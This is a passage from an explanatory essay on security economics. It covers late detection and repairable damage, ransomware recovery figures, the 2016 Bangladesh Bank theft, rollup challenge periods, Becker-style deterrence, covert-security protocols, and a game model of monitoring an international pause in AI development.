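The copilot wanted asylum and nobody was hurt. Switzerland still improved its reaction time, since better radar would not have helped it against a more dangerous hijacker. According to Swissinfo (2020), two armed jets have been ready to take off within 15 minutes at any hour since the end of 2020. This required about 100 additional posts and costs about 30 million Swiss francs a year.

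Farhang and Grossklags built a mathematical game to work out which of the three times a defender should improve. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a server. The attacker strikes at regular intervals of length A, and each attack takes time P to succeed. The defender checks the server at regular intervals of length C. If the attacker is in control at a check, the defender needs time D to detect this and time R to restore the server to a safe state. Each player's payoff is the share of time they are in control minus the cost of their moves.

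The model assumes that the defender cannot detect an attack until it has succeeded, which is more pessimistic than Schwartau's formula. An alarm can therefore shorten a takeover but never prevent one. The model also makes two optimistic assumptions, that a check always finds a successful attack and that P, D and R never vary.

If the defender checks often enough compared with how often the attacker strikes (C ≤ A − P − D − R), the defender's share of time in control is

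1 − (C/2 + D + R)/A

After taking control, the attacker keeps it for an average of C/2 until the next check, and then for another D + R. P does not affect this total, because a stronger barrier delays each takeover without shortening it. Suppose the attacker strikes every 100 days, the defender checks every 20 days, and P, D and R are five days each. The defender is then in control 80% of the time. Doubling P would not change that share, but cutting D from five days to one would raise it to 84%.

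If the defender checks rarely (C ≥ A + P + D + R), the share is

(A/2 + P)/C

When checks are rare, D and R don't affect how long the defender stays in control. After each repair, the defender keeps the server until the next attack succeeds. That attack starts A/2 later on average and takes time P. The attacker then stays in control until the next check. If attacks come every 20 days, P is 5 days and checks come every 100 days, the defender is in control 15% of the time. Doubling P raises this to 20%, but a faster response doesn't change it. In this model, a company should spend its money on stronger barriers if it rarely looks for intruders, and on faster detection and response if it looks often.

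Farhang and Grossklags also calculate an equilibrium, a pair of intervals that neither player would gain by changing. With P = 3, D = 10, R = 1 and costs of 5 for a check, 10 for a repair and 0.5 for an attack, they find that the attacker attacks every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9. But by their own payoff formula, this is not an equilibrium. The defender would be in control about 36% of the time, while its costs would equal the value of being in control 52% of the time. Checking less often would reduce this loss, so the defender would do better to stop checking altogether.

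The model fits attackers who profit from every hour of control, such as those who send spam from a hijacked server. It fits data theft much less well, because an intruder who needs five minutes to copy the customer file can take all of it during the 20% of the time when the defender is not in control.

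## Which kinds of damage can be undone

An alarm that comes too late to stop an attack may still be early enough if the company can undo the damage. The company with the hacked server can usually restore an altered payment record or an encrypted disk, at least for a while, but it cannot take back a copied customer file.

### What a repair requires

Suppose an intruder changes a supplier's bank account number early on Tuesday, and a clerk notices on Friday. The company could restore Monday evening's backup, but it would lose every order and invoice that staff have entered since then. If it has a complete log of changes, it can restore that backup and then repeat every later change except the intruder's. This repairs the records, but if the company has already paid an invoice into the false account, it still has to get the money back.

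To restore records or disks, the company needs a copy from before the damage, kept where the intruder could not reach it. It also needs to know when the intruder first got in, because intruders often create accounts for themselves or install hidden programs before they do anything people notice. If the company restores the whole server from last night's backup, it may restore the intruder's access too.

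An intruder who goes undetected for a long time can therefore spoil the backups. Suppose the company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. If it discovers the intruder after 14 days, the median in Mandiant's investigations, the 16 oldest backups are clean. If discovery takes 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, no clean backup is left. The company can still reinstall its programs from the manufacturers' originals and take only the data from a recent backup. This is often enough against ransomware, because the data were intact until the encryption began.

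Recent backups don't help if the intruder has been quietly changing payment records for four months, because those backups contain the altered records too. If the company also kept one backup a month for a year, it would have a clean copy, but it would have to reconstruct at least four months of work from the log. If the log goes back only 90 days, nobody can tell from it which backup is the last clean one.

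### How often ransomware victims get their data back

For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack. Attackers had encrypted data in 56% of cases. Of the victims whose data was encrypted, 66% restored data from backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Some did both, and only 2% recovered nothing.

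In a 2026 survey by Veeam, which sells backup software, only 28% of ransomware victims fully restored their data, as Compare the Cloud reports. The average victim recovered 72% of its data.

Attackers also target backups because they know that a working backup makes their encryption nearly worthless. Computer Weekly reports earlier research by Veeam in which 89% of ransomware attacks targeted the victim's backup storage. In those attacks, a third of the backup stores suffered changes or deletions. Sophos recommends keeping backups offline or in a form that nobody can alter, and testing them regularly. Veeam found in 2025 that 98% of organisations surveyed had a written plan for ransomware, but only 44% had included how often to make backups and how to verify them.

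Results also differ a lot between countries. According to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), the share of British victims who used backups rose from 39% to 78% in a year, while the share who paid and got data back fell from 54% to 18%. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026), 60% of American victims used backups and 56% paid. The worldwide survey included 1,214 victims with encrypted data across 17 countries, an average of about 70 per country, so chance may explain part of the British change.

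Even a complete restoration doesn't undo all the damage. In the worldwide survey, 55% of victims fully recovered within a week and 83% within a month. Excluding any ransom, the median cost was $375,000 and the mean was $1.7 million. A company can make up for a lost week with money or overtime, but a hospital that gets its disks back after a week can't go back and give patients the treatment they needed that week.

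### Extortion with stolen data

Backups cannot undo the theft of information, which many extortionists now rely on. Coveware, a Veeam-owned firm that handles extortion cases for victims, found data theft in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 (*Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, 2026). In Sophos's survey, only 16% of attacks involved both encryption and theft, and another 2% involved extortion without encryption. The figures differ partly because Sophos also counted the 41% of attacks that victims stopped before encryption, whereas Coveware's clients come to it because they face extortion. Some of Sophos's respondents may also not have noticed a theft.

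A victim who pays to have disks decrypted can test the key immediately, but nobody can check a promise to delete stolen data. In February 2024, police from several countries raided LockBit, a ransomware group that had attacked about 7,000 victims in two years. Veeam reports that investigators found the group had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, although victims had paid it to do so.

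Even if an extortionist deletes stolen data as promised, other copies may exist. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the theft of customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company, in June 2026. After someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it and the names of the affected companies, which then faced further extortion.

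Victims have become less willing to pay for such promises. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in an early campaign by the group CL0P, which stole data from more than a hundred organisations. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who had suffered theft without encryption paid, the lowest share it has recorded. The thefts can still do as much harm, since a victim who refuses to pay is still exposed. Payment may delay publication, which is worth a lot to some victims. The average payment in the same quarter rose to $1.88 million, although the median was only $150,000. Coveware attributes the high average largely to a group that stole confidential files from prominent law firms.

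As with card numbers, the company can make stolen passwords less useful by changing them. A stolen draft of its quarterly results loses its value to a thief once the company publishes the results. Medical histories stay sensitive for much longer. If the company encrypted the file before the theft, the thief can't read it without the key, but may keep it in the hope of breaking the encryption later.

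### The Bangladesh Bank theft

A payment can be easy to reverse in the morning and impossible to reverse by noon. In February 2016, intruders in the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent forged payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The orders told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), where Bangladesh Bank had an account, to pay out $951 million. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, and later reports give these amounts:

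| What happened to the money | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The New York Fed never paid it | 850 |
| It went to Sri Lanka and came back | 20 |
| It went to Manila and thieves withdrew it | 81 |
| Bangladesh later recovered part of the $81 million | about 14 to 18 |

The New York Fed stopped most of the money partly by luck. It usually checked for unusual transactions only the day after a payment request, and five of the 35 orders went through automatically. Many of the others contained the word "Jupiter", the name of the street of a bank branch in Manila. A shipping company under American sanctions had the same name, so staff looked at those orders more closely.

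The $20 million that the Bangladesh Bank thieves tried to send to Sri Lanka had already left New York when banks noticed a spelling mistake. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* explains that the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fundation" in the supposed recipient's name, which led two banks handling the transfer to query it. These banks still held the money, so they could cancel the payment and return it.

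The $81 million reached four accounts in Manila on Friday, 5 February. Some officials at the receiving bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), were suspicious and froze the accounts that evening. They lifted the freeze about an hour later, after the branch manager vouched for the transactions.

Meanwhile, Bangladesh Bank did not know about the theft. The intruders had disabled the printer that printed its SWIFT messages, and staff took this for an ordinary fault. They discovered the forged orders on Saturday, about a day and a half after the intruders started sending them. They emailed, telephoned and faxed the New York Fed, but it monitored those channels only on weekdays. By the time Bangladesh Bank's own SWIFT connection was working again on Monday, RCBC was closed for Chinese New Year.

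There was still time to save much of the money. *Bangladesh Officials Head to Manila to Seek Recovery of Bank Heist Money* (Toh, 2016) reports from RCBC's internal documents that warnings from Bangladesh Bank began reaching RCBC's settlements department at 9:15 on Tuesday morning. The department first asked the branch to recall or freeze the funds at 10:59. The branch paid out $58.15 million between 10:24 and 11:35. According to a former senator who led an inquiry, only $15.2 million had left before 11:19, so about $43 million left between 11:19 and 11:35, more than two hours after the first warning.

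The money stolen from Bangladesh Bank disappeared into Manila's casinos. Dhaka Tribune's *Court orders $81m to be seized from Filipino bank* reports that a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* mentions the order in January 2026 but lists only about $14 million as recovered from the Philippines. By then, the Bangladeshi police had missed 92 deadlines for their investigation report.

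Lampson observes that almost any financial transaction can be undone, but this is true only while a bank still has the money and someone there is willing to act. In this case the weekend and the holiday gave the defenders more than three days after the money reached Manila, but they used almost none of that time. A longer delay would help only if somebody were on duty during it. A source told Das and Spicer that the New York Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders.

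### Checking results afterwards or demanding proof first

The rules of some blockchain systems allow a period in which false results can be reversed. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and an entry they have accepted is normally final. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, computation is slow and expensive. Systems called rollups therefore process transactions elsewhere and post them to Ethereum in batches, along with a short code that represents the resulting account balances. A dishonest operator could try to take other people's money by posting a code for false balances.

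An optimistic rollup accepts each batch provisionally. According to *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide on Ethereum's website, anyone can recompute the results from the published transactions and has roughly seven days to challenge those results. In the more efficient designs, the operator splits the disputed computation in half, and the challenger picks the half that contains the error. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which Ethereum carries out itself. A computation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

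If the challenger is right, the rollup restores the correct balances and reverses any later results that depended on the false ones. The operator loses a deposit, part of which goes to the challenger. The system destroys the rest so that an operator can't get the whole deposit back by having an accomplice make the challenge.

Reversal works only while the money stays inside the rollup, because transfers on Ethereum are final. Users who want to move money out to Ethereum therefore have to wait until the challenge period ends. A trader can pay them immediately, for a fee, and take over their claim. This is fairly safe for the trader, who can recompute the transactions before paying.

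The scheme needs only one honest participant who checks the results, but that participant must be able to get the transaction data and submit a challenge in time. Publishing the data on Ethereum meets the first requirement, and the challenge period is so long because of the second. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, a post by an organisation that assesses rollups, considers what would happen if a majority of Ethereum's validators, who decide which transactions enter the ledger, conspired to keep a challenge out. The honest users would have to split off and continue the ledger without them. L2BEAT estimates that noticing the attack, agreeing on a split and carrying it out would take about six days, which leaves one day of the seven-day challenge period for the dispute. In Schwartau's terms, P is seven days, which is just long enough for D + R.

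L2BEAT has lowered the minimum to five days for less mature rollups, because it no longer requires them to withstand such a conspiracy. It allows four days for network failures and one for an attacker who bribes validators to leave out the challenge. In a pessimistic model, a defender facing an attacker with $100 billion to spend on bribes would have to offer a fee of about $14 million to get the challenge accepted within a day. One honest participant with a laptop might notice the fraud but be unable to afford to stop it. The dispute procedures may also have flaws. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that there are weaknesses in all three designs it considers for letting anyone challenge a result.

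Other rollups require a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that the new balances follow correctly from the transactions. Ethereum checks the proof before accepting the batch, so false results don't take effect and nobody has to watch for them. Users also don't have to wait for a challenge period. But producing the proofs takes much more computation, as Chainscore Labs notes. The proof system must also be sound, because no later challenge can catch a false result that it lets through. L2BEAT nevertheless encourages optimistic rollups to consider switching, mainly to shorten withdrawals.

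Both methods work because a computer can determine whether a batch follows the rules. Neither helps against a thief who steals a user's secret key and signs a transfer with it. The transfer follows the rules, so a challenge would fail and an honest operator could produce a valid proof for it. The five orders that the New York Fed paid were also correctly formatted and authenticated. Someone could recognise them as theft only by noticing that they were unlike Bangladesh Bank's usual payments or by asking the bank whether it had sent them.

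### What late detection is still good for

Discovering an attack can prevent further damage even when the damage already done is permanent. If a thief copies a few customer records every night, a company that discovers the theft after a month can protect most of the records the thief would otherwise take in a year. If the thief copied the whole file on the first night, the company can no longer protect those records, but it can still find out how the thief got in and stop the next one from using the same route.

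Other potential victims can benefit too. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 press release *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the Bangladesh theft to a North Korean group that broke into several other banks by similar methods between 2015 and 2018. During the investigation, the FBI told victims how the group worked so they could prevent further intrusions.

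Nuclear sites have a further use for late detection. They hold regular inventories because an employee may steal material without setting off an alarm. Sicherhan's 1980s paper *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* points out that an inventory can speed up the recovery of stolen material and help expose a hoax. If someone falsely claims to have stolen uranium and makes threats, the authorities can respond much more sensibly once they know nothing is missing.

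Companies face the same problem when an extortionist claims to have their data. Coveware by Veeam warns that extortionists who work alone or in small groups may exaggerate what they hold, and advises victims to check samples and test the claims. A company can do this much better if it has a reliable record of everything that left its server.

A check that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was more likely to find a real theft. Suppose the authorities think there is a 50% chance that the uranium thief is telling the truth. If an inventory that would detect 90% of thefts finds nothing missing, the chance falls to about 9% (0.05/0.55). If the inventory would detect only 50% of thefts, the chance falls to 33%.

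Repeating the inventory helps less if the thief can falsify it. In Sicherhan's model, experts estimate how likely the first check is to reveal a theft, and how likely the second is to reveal it if the first has failed. If both probabilities are 50%, four checks have about a 94% chance of revealing the theft. But a thief who has fooled the first check will probably know how to fool the next. In one of Sicherhan's examples, the probability drops from 50% at the first check to 10% at the second, and the model extrapolates to 7% and 5% for the next two. Four checks then have only about a 60% chance of revealing the theft. An employee who carries out the daily check alone can hide a theft from it indefinitely, so sites may gain more from rotating who takes the inventory than from taking it more often.

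## How likely capture must be to deter an attacker

A defender who can neither stop nor undo an attack may still deter attackers if they expect to be caught and punished. How often the defender must catch them depends on how much the attackers stand to gain and lose. Economists developed this calculation for crime in general, and cryptographers use much the same one to design systems that tolerate a risk of cheating.

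### The expected penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published 1968) treats crime as a choice like any other, in which people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else.

Suppose an attack brings a gain g, the defender catches the attacker with probability p, and the penalty costs the attacker S. An attacker who keeps the gain even after capture makes g − pS on average. If only this average matters to the attacker, the penalty is a sufficient deterrent when

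S > g/p

If the defender takes the gain back on capture, the attacker makes (1 − p)g − pS on average, and the condition becomes

S > g(1 − p)/p

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives both conditions for a system that fines suppliers who contradict their own signed records. A customer may have installed a counterfeit part before anyone notices the contradiction, so Cochinescu advises planning for the case in which the cheat keeps the gain. For a gain of 100, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

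| Probability of capture | If the attacker loses the gain | If the attacker keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 11 | 111 |

Taking back the attacker's gain, g, always lowers the required penalty by g. This is a tiny share of the penalty when capture is rare, but the share grows as capture becomes more likely.

The conditions also imply that, for a given penalty, the probability of capture must exceed g/S if the attacker keeps the gain, and g/(g + S) if the attacker loses it. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 80, an attacker who keeps the gain profits by 20 even if capture is certain. If the defender takes the gain back, a 56% chance of capture is enough to deter the attack.

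Becker defines the probability of capture, p, as the share of offences that end in conviction, so detection alone doesn't count. Suppose a company notices half of all thefts, investigators identify the thief in a fifth of those cases, and courts convict half of the thieves identified. Then p is only 5%. Deterring a thief who keeps a gain of 100 takes a penalty of 2,000, but a company that considered only its detection rate would calculate 200.

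### Rare capture and severe penalties

Catching people is expensive, while doubling a fine costs almost nothing. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which makes an expected penalty of $100. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance has the same expected penalty. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly.

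Offenders may be unable to pay a large enough fine. If a thief can sell the customer file for $50,000 and has a 1% chance of capture, the fine would have to be $5 million. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory since Becker, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain that crimes such as robbery are punished with prison because the chance of catching the offender is often low, so the necessary fine would be more than most offenders own. But if offenders care less about the later years of a sentence than the first ones, doubling the sentence doesn't make up for halving the chance of capture.

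Very harsh penalties for minor crimes can also encourage worse ones. Stigler points out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Similarly, an intruder who already faces the maximum sentence for logging in faces no further penalty for stealing the customer file.

Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence too, because they gain less by staying innocent. Suppose investigators are equally likely to pick out an innocent person and a guilty one. If courts then acquit a share *a* of the guilty and convict a share *c* of the innocent, committing the offence raises a person's expected penalty by only

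p(1 − a − c)S

Suppose that guilty and innocent people each face a 10% chance of investigation, and that the penalty is 1,000. If 20% of the guilty people investigated are acquitted and 10% of the innocent people are convicted, offending raises a person's expected penalty by 70, compared with 100 if there were no errors. An offence that brings a gain of 80 is then worth committing. False alarms can therefore weaken deterrence as well as waste analysts' time, if a company punishes people without checking its alarms properly.

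### Repeated attacks

The defender will probably catch an attacker who keeps trying. If p is the probability of capture on each attempt, Stigler gives the probability of at least one capture in n attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, the defender has about an 88% chance of catching the attacker at least once in twenty attempts (1 − 0.9^20). This assumes that p stays the same, but Stigler expected it to rise after each arrest as the police learned the offender's habits.

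The attacks can be profitable even with an 88% chance of capture. Suppose a thief steals 100 at a time until caught, and keeps the gains from every earlier theft. If the chance of capture is 10% each time, the thief succeeds nine times on average before being caught, and gains 900. With a penalty of 500, the thief still comes out 400 ahead on average. The penalty has to exceed 900 to make the thefts unprofitable, the same as for a single theft.

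Repetition helps the defender more if capture also exposes the earlier thefts. Suppose the company can use its log to prove those thefts and recover everything stolen. After four successful thefts, a fifth attempt has a 90% chance of gaining another 100 and a 10% chance of losing the 400 already stolen and paying the penalty of 500. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 90, so the thief has no reason to continue. A good log can therefore limit the number of thefts even if it doesn't make capture more likely. But the thief still has a 66% chance of completing the first four thefts without being caught.

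Stigler also concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to commit a few very large crimes instead of many small ones. If every download carries a 10% risk of capture, a thief who copies the customer file in one download is much less likely to be caught than one who copies it in twenty. The defender can counteract this incentive by making large downloads much more likely to raise an alarm.

### Covert security

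Cryptographers can prove how likely some systems are to catch a cheater. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a company and want to know how many customers they have in common, but neither will show the other a customer file. They can use secure computation, a method of exchanging encrypted messages that reveals only the answer. The fastest versions are safe only if both sides follow the rules. Versions that withstood any kind of cheating were orders of magnitude slower, according to *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012).

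Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a compromise for participants who would cheat if they could get away with it but who fear for their reputation. They first considered requiring security only against cheaters whose messages no practical computation can distinguish from honest ones. This fails for two reasons. Even if a test exists that would expose a cheater, the honest participants may not know it, and if they build a particular test into the system, the cheater can study it and find a way round it. The definition also offers no protection against anyone willing to take even a tiny risk, so someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of exposure might learn everybody's secrets every time.

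They then considered requiring the system to catch every cheating participant with at least some fixed probability, such as 50%. No system can do this, because a participant who cheats only 1% of the time can be caught at most 1% of the time.

The final definition therefore requires the honest side to catch a participant with at least ε times the probability that the participant cheats successfully. The number ε is called the deterrence factor. If ε is 50%, a participant who cheats successfully 1% of the time must face at least a 0.5% chance of capture.

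Cryptographers don't always use the term "covert adversary" in this sense. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a study of ways to check computations on encrypted data, describes a covert adversary as one who attacks when the probability of detection is negligible. Security against such an adversary doesn't guarantee security against one willing to take a greater risk of detection. This was one of Aumann and Lindell's reasons for rejecting their first definition.

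### Opening all the copies but one

Aumann and Lindell adapted an existing method to achieve a chosen deterrence factor. In the existing method, Alice writes the agreed calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps, and scrambles it so that Bob can run it without seeing the values inside. Since Bob can't read the circuit, Alice could send him one that calculates something else.

Alice therefore scrambles the circuit twice, with different random keys, and sends Bob both copies. Bob picks one at random and Alice gives him all its keys, so he can unscramble it and check that it does the agreed calculation. If it does, they use the other copy for the real data. Alice supplies the keys for her data only after the check, so the copy Bob unscrambles reveals nothing about her customers. If she falsified one copy, Bob has a 50% chance of picking it to check.

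With ten copies, Bob opens nine. If Alice falsifies one copy, he misses it only if it is the one he leaves closed, so he catches her with probability 9/10. If she falsifies two or more, he is certain to open at least one of them. The course notes *Lecture 27* (Katz and Wang, 2013) give the general result that checking all but one of ℓ copies yields a deterrence factor of 1 − 1/ℓ. Raising the factor from 90% to 99% therefore takes 100 copies instead of ten.

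Picking copies at random isn't enough by itself, because Alice might build a circuit with two sets of keys, one that makes it look correct and another that makes it do something else. She would hand over the harmless keys if Bob opened that copy and the harmful ones if he used it. To prevent this, she has to commit to the keys for her own data before Bob chooses.

She might also claim that her computer crashed whenever Bob picks a false copy. If Bob accepts this excuse, her cheating can succeed half the time without ever being exposed. Aumann and Lindell's basic system therefore counts stopping as cheating. They argue that an honest participant can save everything to disk and resume after a crash. A more resource-intensive version lets Bob collect the keys without Alice learning which copy he is checking, so she must decide whether to risk cheating before she knows his choice.

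A cheat who accepts the risk of being caught can still try. With ten copies of the circuit, an attempt to use a single false one succeeds one time in ten. Aumann and Lindell stress that a successful cheat may learn the other side's private data or falsify the result.

In the two weaker versions of the three-version definition, a cheat who is caught may still learn the secrets and keep them. In the strictest version, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. If the secrets are worth 100 to Alice and she loses 120 if exposed, the chance of capture must exceed 83% to deter her when she keeps the secrets after capture, but only 45% when she doesn't. Nobody can take back a stolen secret, but catching the cheat before the secret leaks deters her as much as taking it back would.

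### Proof that convinces other people

Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, Bob finds out that Alice has cheated, but he can't prove it to anyone else because he could have invented the messages himself. Asharov and Orlandi point out that this may not worry a powerful company dealing with an individual citizen, since nobody would believe the citizen without evidence.

One system gives Bob a certificate he can publish when he catches Alice cheating. Alice prepares a signed answer to every check that Bob might choose. Bob receives the signed answer to the check he chose, and Alice doesn't learn which one he took. Each signature also covers the check that the answer is for. Otherwise Alice could give the same harmless answer to every check, and Bob couldn't prove that it was meant for a different one. Having both sides sign every message would not be enough, because Alice could refuse to sign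 the incriminating one, and the evidence might reveal Bob's private data.

A certificate can lower the chance of capture needed to deter Alice. Suppose she gains 100 if she cheats successfully. If Bob catches her, she gets none of that gain, and she loses 50 if only Bob knows or 900 if her cheating becomes public. Without a certificate, Bob has to catch her at least 67% of the time, but with one, 10% is enough. Asharov and Orlandi found that certificates made the computation only slightly less efficient.

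Asharov and Orlandi require that nobody be able to forge such a certificate against an honest participant. Aumann and Lindell had already required that the system never flag an honest participant as a cheat, because otherwise a guilty one could blame a technical fault.

In Cochinescu's supply-chain system, each supplier pays a deposit in advance and signs its records. If a supplier signs two records that can't both be true, such as two locations for the same goods at the same time, anyone can publish the pair and the supplier loses the deposit without a court being involved. Because the deposit is already paid, the penalty works even if the supplier can't be found or couldn't pay a fine later. If two suppliers contradict each other, the system penalises neither automatically, because the records don't show which of them lied.

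Honest suppliers are not fully protected, however, because a thief who steals a supplier's signing key can sign contradictory records in its name and make it lose its deposit. The system also misses a supplier who lies consistently. It relies on people to look for contradictions, and Cochinescu warns that too few may do so, because checking is costly and only the first to report a contradiction gets the reward. Even if many people check, ten who run the same check on the same records are no better than one, as with sensors that share a weakness.

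### A pause agreement between rival countries

Countries can't usually fine each other, but they can threaten to stop cooperating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two rival countries to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Either country might secretly continue. If the other finds out in time, it resumes its own programme and both are back in a race. Gan assumes these payoffs for each country, before the cost of monitoring:

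| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country gets 2.5 if it keeps the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes detection, and 1.0 if it cheats and is detected. Cheating has no expected advantage once the probability of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The same condition applies to a thief who gains 0.7 if he escapes but, if caught, loses that gain and receives a penalty of 1.5.

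A country that cheats anyway at this threshold succeeds about 68% of the time. The agreement therefore depends on both governments seeing their interests roughly as Gan assumes. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, which underlie them. If a successful secret advance were worth 5.0 instead of 3.2, the probability of detection would have to reach 62.5%.

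More monitoring would make cheating less likely to succeed, but in Gan's example each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't spend more than that on monitoring. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.86 at the start of the pause. Spending the full 1.5 would raise the probability of detection to only about 49%. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and would cost far more than each country gains from the agreement.

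Deterrence also gets more expensive as the pause goes on. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which gives its rival that long to discover the breach and respond. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years, catching up would take less than six months. Monitoring then has to work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32%, and from month 19 it costs more than the countries are willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about month 32.

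Detection doesn't deter an attacker if the victim wouldn't respond. In Gan's main example, resuming the race is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat to resume is credible. Gan also considers a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather fall behind than race, so no amount of monitoring deters its rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

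### Attackers outside the calculation

Some attackers cannot be punished because a government protects them or nobody can identify them, so S is close to zero. If an attack also costs them nothing, it is worth trying whenever they have some chance of keeping the gain. If it does cost them something, deterrence by denial can still work. For example, if an attempt costs 10 and success is worth 100, stopping more than 90% of attempts makes them unprofitable without any penalty.

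Other attackers value success so much that no penalty could outweigh it. If an attacker stands to gain $1 billion, has a 50% chance of being caught, and would keep the money either way, deterrence requires a penalty of $2 billion. Some attackers want something other than money. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of research on punishment and crime, concludes that terrorists are usually not driven by weighing costs against benefits. For them, a higher probability of capture may make little difference unless it also means that the defender stops the attack.

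Attackers may also misjudge their chance of capture. Polinsky and Shavell note that behaviour depends on the probability people perceive, not the actual one. With a 10% chance of capture and a penalty of 1,500, a theft that brings in 100 is not worth attempting. A thief who believes the chance is 5% will attempt it anyway, and has a 90% chance of getting away with it. Misjudgment can also help the defender. Tyler says legal systems rely heavily on people overestimating their risk of capture.

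Some cryptographers have tried to allow for a mixture of attackers. Fujita, Koshiba and Yasunaga (2021), in *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries*, study messages sent over several channels, some of which an attacker controls. If the attacker doesn't mind being detected, perfectly secure delivery without an additional public channel is possible only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the channels. If the attacker cares above all about staying undetected, one channel outside the attacker's control is enough.

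But Fujita and his colleagues think it may be unrealistic to assume that every attacker is rational, so they also allow for one who doesn't fear detection. The guarantee is then much weaker. With ten channels, if this attacker controls three, their method works only if each of the other attackers controls at most one.

Deterrence is least suitable against attackers who need to succeed only once. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given the cost of preventing them. Polinsky and Shavell show that if an offence does harm h and the chance of capture is fixed at p, the ideal fine is h/p. Under that fine, anyone who gains more than the harm they cause will still commit the offence, and in this theory they should. Stigler objected that society hardly counts a murderer's or an arsonist's gain as a benefit.

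The calculation also covers only one attacker, while a defender may face many. Suppose 1,000 people could carry out an attack, and a 10% chance of capture deters 999 of them. The remaining person has a 90% chance of escaping capture on the first attempt. Deterring the other 999 is a very good result for the company if the attack is a small theft, but it doesn't protect the customer file if a single attack can release all of it.

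## Evidence on whether detection deters attackers

The expected penalty can be used to estimate how likely capture must be to deter an attacker who weighs risks against benefits. Researchers have studied whether real attackers respond this way by showing warnings to intruders on decoy computers, telling professional testers to expect deception, and counting attacks before and after police raids. The results vary a lot, partly because an alarm leads to a penalty for only some attackers.

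### What has to follow an alarm

Around 1960, the debate on nuclear arms control was mostly about how to detect a country that secretly broke an agreement. The American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen next. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. He developed this in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) reviews in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

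If a country discovers that another has secretly broken their agreement to stop testing nuclear weapons, it can resume its own tests. Iklé called this a restorative measure because it brings back the military situation that existed before the agreement, and he expected it to deter poorly. The violator gains if the test goes undetected and is no worse off than before the agreement if it is caught, so it still gains on average unless detection is certain.

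Iklé assumes that the violator doesn't mind losing the agreement. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, both countries prefer the pause to a race, so a country that cheats loses something when the race resumes. An intruder on a company's server has no such agreement to lose.

Iklé therefore thought punitive measures would deter better. For example, the injured country could build up its forces until the violator was worse off than before. But it would have to pay for those forces and risk a more intense arms race. It might also decide not to endanger its other policies over a violation that had already happened, and Iklé thought people around the world forgot violations too quickly for world opinion to help much. A violator who expects the injured country to give in has little reason to fear detection, however likely it is.

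Other governments also have to believe the evidence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, which concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts says governments may also find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to help punish a violator. They have even less reason to help if the violation doesn't threaten them. For instance, Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in making North Korea comply with it.

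### Attribution as a matter of degree

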